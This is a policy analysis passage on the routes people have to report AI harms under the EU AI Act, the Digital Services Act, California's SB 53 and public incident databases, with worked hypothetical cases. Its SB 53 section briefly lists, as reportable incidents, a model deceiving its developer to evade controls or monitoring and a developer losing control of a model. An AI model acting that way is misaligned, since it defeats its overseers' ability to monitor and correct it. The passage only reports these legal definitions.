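| DSA, Article 16: illegal content | Nobody | Any person or organisation | The platform | No fixed deadline | The platform must confirm receipt and give its decision |
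| SB 53: critical safety incidents | Developers of frontier models | Any member of the public | California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers have 15 days, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority to imminent danger | The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's |

### What developers must report under the AI Act

The Act defines high-risk systems mainly by their use, such as hiring, education, migration control and access to essential services. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition of a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Near misses do not count, but breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights do, so a hiring program that discriminates could cause a serious incident without physically injuring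 anyone.

The deadlines run from the day the developer, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, so a company that never hears about a harm doesn't have to report it. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the developer, but the Act gives a rejected job applicant no part in this process. Article 73 helps authorities learn what companies already know, but does little for people whose reports never reach a company. The European Commission's reporting template may also leave out some of these people. Sidhu and colleagues note that it focuses on harmed users, while a similar framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers a broader range of people.

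Article 55 imposes a separate duty for the most powerful general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Complaints and explanations

Anyone may complain under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, including someone who has never used the system and does not live in the EU. The complainant needs grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act. Being harmed is not enough, because a system can comply with the Act and still make a serious mistake about her. The market surveillance authority must consider her complaint in its work and handle it under its own procedures, but the Act does not entitle her to a decision or to compensation.

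Article 86 also lets people ask for a clear explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The request goes to the organisation that made the decision, so people do not have to find out who wrote the software. Florence Atieno, in Nairobi, received no such explanation when the automated line rejected her insurance appeal.

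For now, Articles 73 and 86 have little practical effect because almost all the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, changed the Act's timetable. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, under which the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. Articles 73, 85 and 86 are not among the exceptions, so all three are formally in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delayed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products covered by certain EU product-safety laws.

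Until then, a developer can argue that no system yet counts as high-risk and so it has nothing to report. When the European Commission issued draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, it still expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026 (*AI Act*, 2025). The delay also affects deployers' duty to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. That duty will apply from December 2027, and many people would need this information before they could use Article 86.

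People can use Article 85 to complain about breaches of the rules already in force. These include the ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without the depicted person's explicit consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

### Notices to platforms under the Digital Services Act

The DSA gives people who report a post much more than the AI Act gives people who complain about an AI system. Platforms must let anyone, with or without an account, report content that is illegal under EU or member-state law. Reporters must explain why the content is illegal and provide its exact web address. They must normally also give their name and email address, but not when reporting child sexual abuse.

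The platform must confirm that it received the notice, decide in a timely way and tell her how to challenge the decision. It must also tell her if it used automated means to decide. Human Rights Myanmar could only suspect that Facebook was closing its reports automatically. If the DSA had applied to those reports, Facebook would have had to disclose whether it was.

On larger platforms, a person whose notice fails can appeal to the company for free within six months. She can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision does not bind the platform. The person who posted the content gets a statement of reasons and can also appeal, which the US Take It Down Act does not guarantee.

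*Trusted flaggers* are organisations whose notices platforms must handle with priority. A national authority appoints them after checking their expertise, accuracy and independence from the platforms. The Commission publishes their names, and the flaggers must publish yearly reports on what they flagged and how the platforms responded. Meta has not published this information for its Trusted Partners. But only organisations established in the EU can apply to be trusted flaggers, which excludes a monitoring group in Yangon or Addis Ababa.

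Users can also complain to a national authority that a platform has broken the DSA, for example by ignoring notices. Only users located in the EU have this right. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, but only risks within the EU, so Facebook can comply fully without assessing the risk of ethnic violence in Ethiopia.

### California's narrow definition

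SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which it defines by the enormous amount of computation used in their training. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
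- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The law limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through specified dangers such as help with biological weapons. A developer may have to report a model's deception before anyone is hurt, but the law does not cover most harms that individuals suffer. The attack in Tumbler Ridge, six weeks after the law took effect, would almost certainly not qualify, because the number of casualties was below the threshold and nobody alleges that a model escaped control or that someone stole its weights.

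Members of the public can use the same reporting system as developers. On the form, they give the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. An ordinary person will rarely know whether a model deceived its developer, so researchers seem more likely to use this route than people like Jane Doe, whose stalker used ChatGPT to write reports about her. Even a well-founded report from the public may go unread, because the office has no duty to review it. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

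An early version of New York's RAISE Act tied reportable incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version adopts California's definition instead.

### How voluntary databases fill up

Public databases define incidents more broadly. The AI Incident Database, for example, includes near misses. People submit published reports through a web form, and editors attach each report to an existing incident or create a new incident. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses a machine-learning model to find incidents in news reports.

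Since both databases rely heavily on the press, a harm usually has to interest a journalist before it appears in them. For example, a journalist's investigation of Kenya's insurance model could qualify, but a household that received a wrong bill would struggle to get its own case recorded. *From Incidents to Insights* notes that news coverage favours surprising or controversial cases, and that people submit only a very small fraction of what the press reports. One frequent submitter stopped looking for articles about an incident when they added nothing new or time ran out.

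According to the paper, almost all the submitted articles are in English. That is good evidence of a bias in what enters the database, but it does not measure how many harms elsewhere are missing. Someone could estimate this by searching a few months of news in Amharic, Burmese and Swahili for AI incidents and checking how many are in the database, though this would still miss harms that no newspaper covered.

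Since 2023, the database's editors have also tagged articles that contain an official public response from whoever built or deployed the system. *From Incidents to Insights* examined the database as it stood in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 articles. Only 48 incidents, or 5%, had a tagged response.

Even this figure is too high, because the 48 incidents had 163 tagged articles and only five of those met the database's definition of a response. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release, and Google's statement about historically inaccurate pictures from Gemini. The companies promised to learn from their mistakes without explaining what they would do differently. Many of the other articles contained reactions from victims, police and politicians, or remarks that journalists or regulators had obtained from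 a company, which often blamed a supplier or customer. The database's editors had hoped companies would submit responses directly, but none of the tagged responses appears to have come that way.

Based on the paper's percentages, about 4% of incidents had a tagged response when one organisation had both built and deployed the system, compared with about 15% when both the developer and the deployer were unknown. Most of the incidents in the second group involved deepfakes, and the tags recorded responses from people other than the developers. For example, after fake nudes of pupils circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, the database collected 21 such responses. Parents organised, the police investigated and members of Congress reintroduced a bill. The case is useful evidence of how a community can respond when it cannot identify a developer, but the school was in the United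 States and the story attracted national and foreign reporters.

The paper also suggests that organisations get better responses than individual users. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay harmed users, but opened an official inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. This comparison is tentative because it rests on very few cases.

### What counts as one incident

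A regulator could require more reports and still learn little if each company counted harms differently. Sidhu and colleagues list many unsolved problems in how to define, monitor, report and analyse incidents. One is how to count a single failure that affects many people or recurs in many places. If Kenya's insurance model overcharges 100,000 households by about $20 a year, the total is about $2 million, but a rule that considers each bill separately would miss it because no household suffers a serious loss.

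Another problem is how to divide responsibility for monitoring when each company sees only part of a failure. The paper also discusses what a report is for. An authority that wants to find the cause needs technical records, but one that only wants to know where to investigate can accept a much shorter report. This choice affects who can report, because a rejected tenant can describe the decision she received but cannot name the model version. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help people without technical knowledge report harm.

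### Three people and the routes open to them

Suppose a Tigrayan living in Bahir Dar finds a Facebook post that gives his address and calls for his death. He can send Meta a notice under the DSA, since the relevant article does not limit notices to Europeans and such a threat is probably illegal in every EU country. But Meta could argue that the DSA covers only its service to people in the EU, and that a post from Ethiopia aimed at Ethiopian readers falls outside it. Even if Meta accepted the notice, it could choose to block the post only in Europe, and the neighbours who might attack him could still see it.

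Because he lives outside the EU, he also cannot complain to an EU authority about how Facebook handled the notice. A death would count as a serious incident under the AI Act, but the Act's reporting duty does not cover Facebook's ranking system, which is not on the high-risk list. SB 53 does not apply either, because the ranking system is not a frontier model and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. A Trusted Partner remains his best chance of a quick removal, and the petition in Kenya may eventually show whether he could sue there. If he lived in Berlin, he could use the DSA's whole procedure, and Facebook would have to tell the police promptly once it became aware of a suspected threat to his life.

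A household in Nairobi charged the wrong insurance premium cannot use any of these three laws, because a Kenyan agency uses the model on people in Kenya, and the model is neither a platform nor a frontier model. The household can use the Social Health Authority's appeal line and the dispute tribunal. It may also be able to use Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, which lets people ask an organisation to reconsider a significant decision made solely by automated means and complain to a data protection commissioner. An exception for decisions authorised by law could limit these rights, because insurance regulations prescribe the means test.

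Moving to France would not immediately solve the household's problem. The AI Act's high-risk list includes software that prices health insurance, but the relevant rules do not apply until December 2027, and systems already in use by then may get a grace period. The Authority could also argue that its model is not AI, because the Commission's 2025 guidance excludes some uses of established methods such as linear regression from the Act's definition. If the model did qualify, the household could ask for an explanation under Article 86, but a single wrong premium would probably still be too small to count as a serious incident.

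A woman depicted in a sexualised picture that Grok posted on X has more options. She can send X a notice under the DSA without an account, and X must give her a decision and let her appeal. The picture must be illegal somewhere in the EU, which is easier to show for a fake nude than for a bikini picture. If someone made the picture in Grok's app and never posted it, she has no web address to put in the notice.

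Since 2 December she has also been able to complain under Article 85 that the generator breaks the EU's new ban. Such a complaint concerns the system itself, so it could protect other women from similar pictures. She can complain from outside the EU, though an authority could act only on the system's availability or use within the EU. The authority would not have to tell her its decision. An American could use the Take It Down Act to get the picture removed, but SB 53 would not help her, because the picture causes no deaths and involves no loss of control.

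### A British parliamentary proposal

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined whether people harmed by AI can get an *effective remedy*, meaning that a competent body hears their complaint and can put the harm right. Drawing on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, the committee concluded that people often don't know AI is affecting them, and that gaps between laws will leave some without redress.

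The committee particularly objected that developers can pass legal responsibility to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to find or prevent faults. This matters in cases like the Kenyan insurance model, where the agency that handles complaints may be unable to correct the software. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026) reports that the committee wants both developers and deployers to check for and prevent human-rights harms. Organisations whose systems significantly affect people would have to disclose that they use AI and explain its purpose clearly. UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) adds that having a person in an automated process should not by itself count as meaningful human involvement.

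The committee also proposes one independent body with legal powers as the central place to raise concerns about AI. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. A tenant rejected by screening software should not have to work out whether her complaint concerns housing, equality or data protection. But the regulators told the committee that they needed more money and closer cooperation as well as legal powers. If a central office only forwarded complaints to underfunded regulators, people would know where to complain but might wait longer for a response.

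The proposal would help people in Britain most. It could help people elsewhere indirectly if developers corrected a shared model, but it would not give the Nairobi household anywhere to complain. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Arguments against wider duties

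Reading and investigating reports costs money. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents in the United States would cost billions of dollars over ten years. It argues that the benefits probably far exceed this cost, because early warnings can prevent expensive attacks. It also predicts that reporting will cost companies less than many other forms of regulation, since they only have to report after something goes wrong.

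If an authority received 10,000 public complaints a year and spent 20 minutes on a first reading of each, it would need about 3,300 hours, or two full-time employees. Properly investigating even 1% of them could cost much more. The authority could control that cost by choosing which cases to pursue, provided it kept the other complaints and looked for patterns in them.

Weak reports can also hide important ones. The California report warns that systems in other fields have sometimes collected so much that useful information was lost. It recommends starting with a narrow list of reportable harms and widening it as officials review what comes in. A narrow list is sensible for a legal duty on companies, but if the public can report only the same harms, officials cannot learn from their files that the list omits a common one. The report also suggests combining mandatory reports from developers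 with voluntary reports from users, which could solve this problem if anyone could report and the voluntary route accepted a wider range of harms.

Incomplete reports can still be useful. The American vaccine reporting system accepts reports without proof that a vaccine caused the illness, yet a statistical test of those reports detected the myocarditis risk among young men. But the California report cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting vaccine reactions is mandatory. A wider duty on AI companies might therefore produce fewer reports than its supporters expect, especially if nobody checks whether companies comply.

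The objection about legal exposure is harder to answer. A company may fear that an honest report will become evidence in a lawsuit, so it may describe the incident vaguely or avoid learning enough about it to have to report it. Aviation has dealt with this problem partly by protecting people who report. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and removes names from reports before sharing them. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

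This arrangement makes pilots more willing to admit mistakes, but AI companies may respond differently. According to the California report, reporting works best for risks that everyone involved wants to reduce. A pilot can die in the same crash as the passengers, whereas a landlord loses little when his screening software wrongly rejects a tenant. AI incidents also rarely get the kind of investigation that follows an air crash. *From Incidents to Insights* cites one exception, the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. Official investigators published enough detail for a researcher to identify 24 sources of risk. Most news stories in the database contain too little detail for that kind of analysis.

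The California report suggests another incentive: exempting developers from some mandatory reporting if they test their systems sufficiently before release and publish a summary. That would reward testing, but it could remove reports about failures the tests missed. For example, a developer that tested a chatbot thoroughly in seven languages might not have to report harm in an eighth.

Confidentiality can also conflict with an injured person's need for evidence. A stalking victim gains little from a developer's frank report if neither she nor a court can see it. American law on air accidents offers a compromise, in which courts hearing damages suits may admit factual reports by National Transportation Safety Board investigators but not the Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash. An AI law could similarly protect a company's early analysis of its own mistakes while giving injured people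 the facts, such as which version of a system was running and when the company first received a warning.
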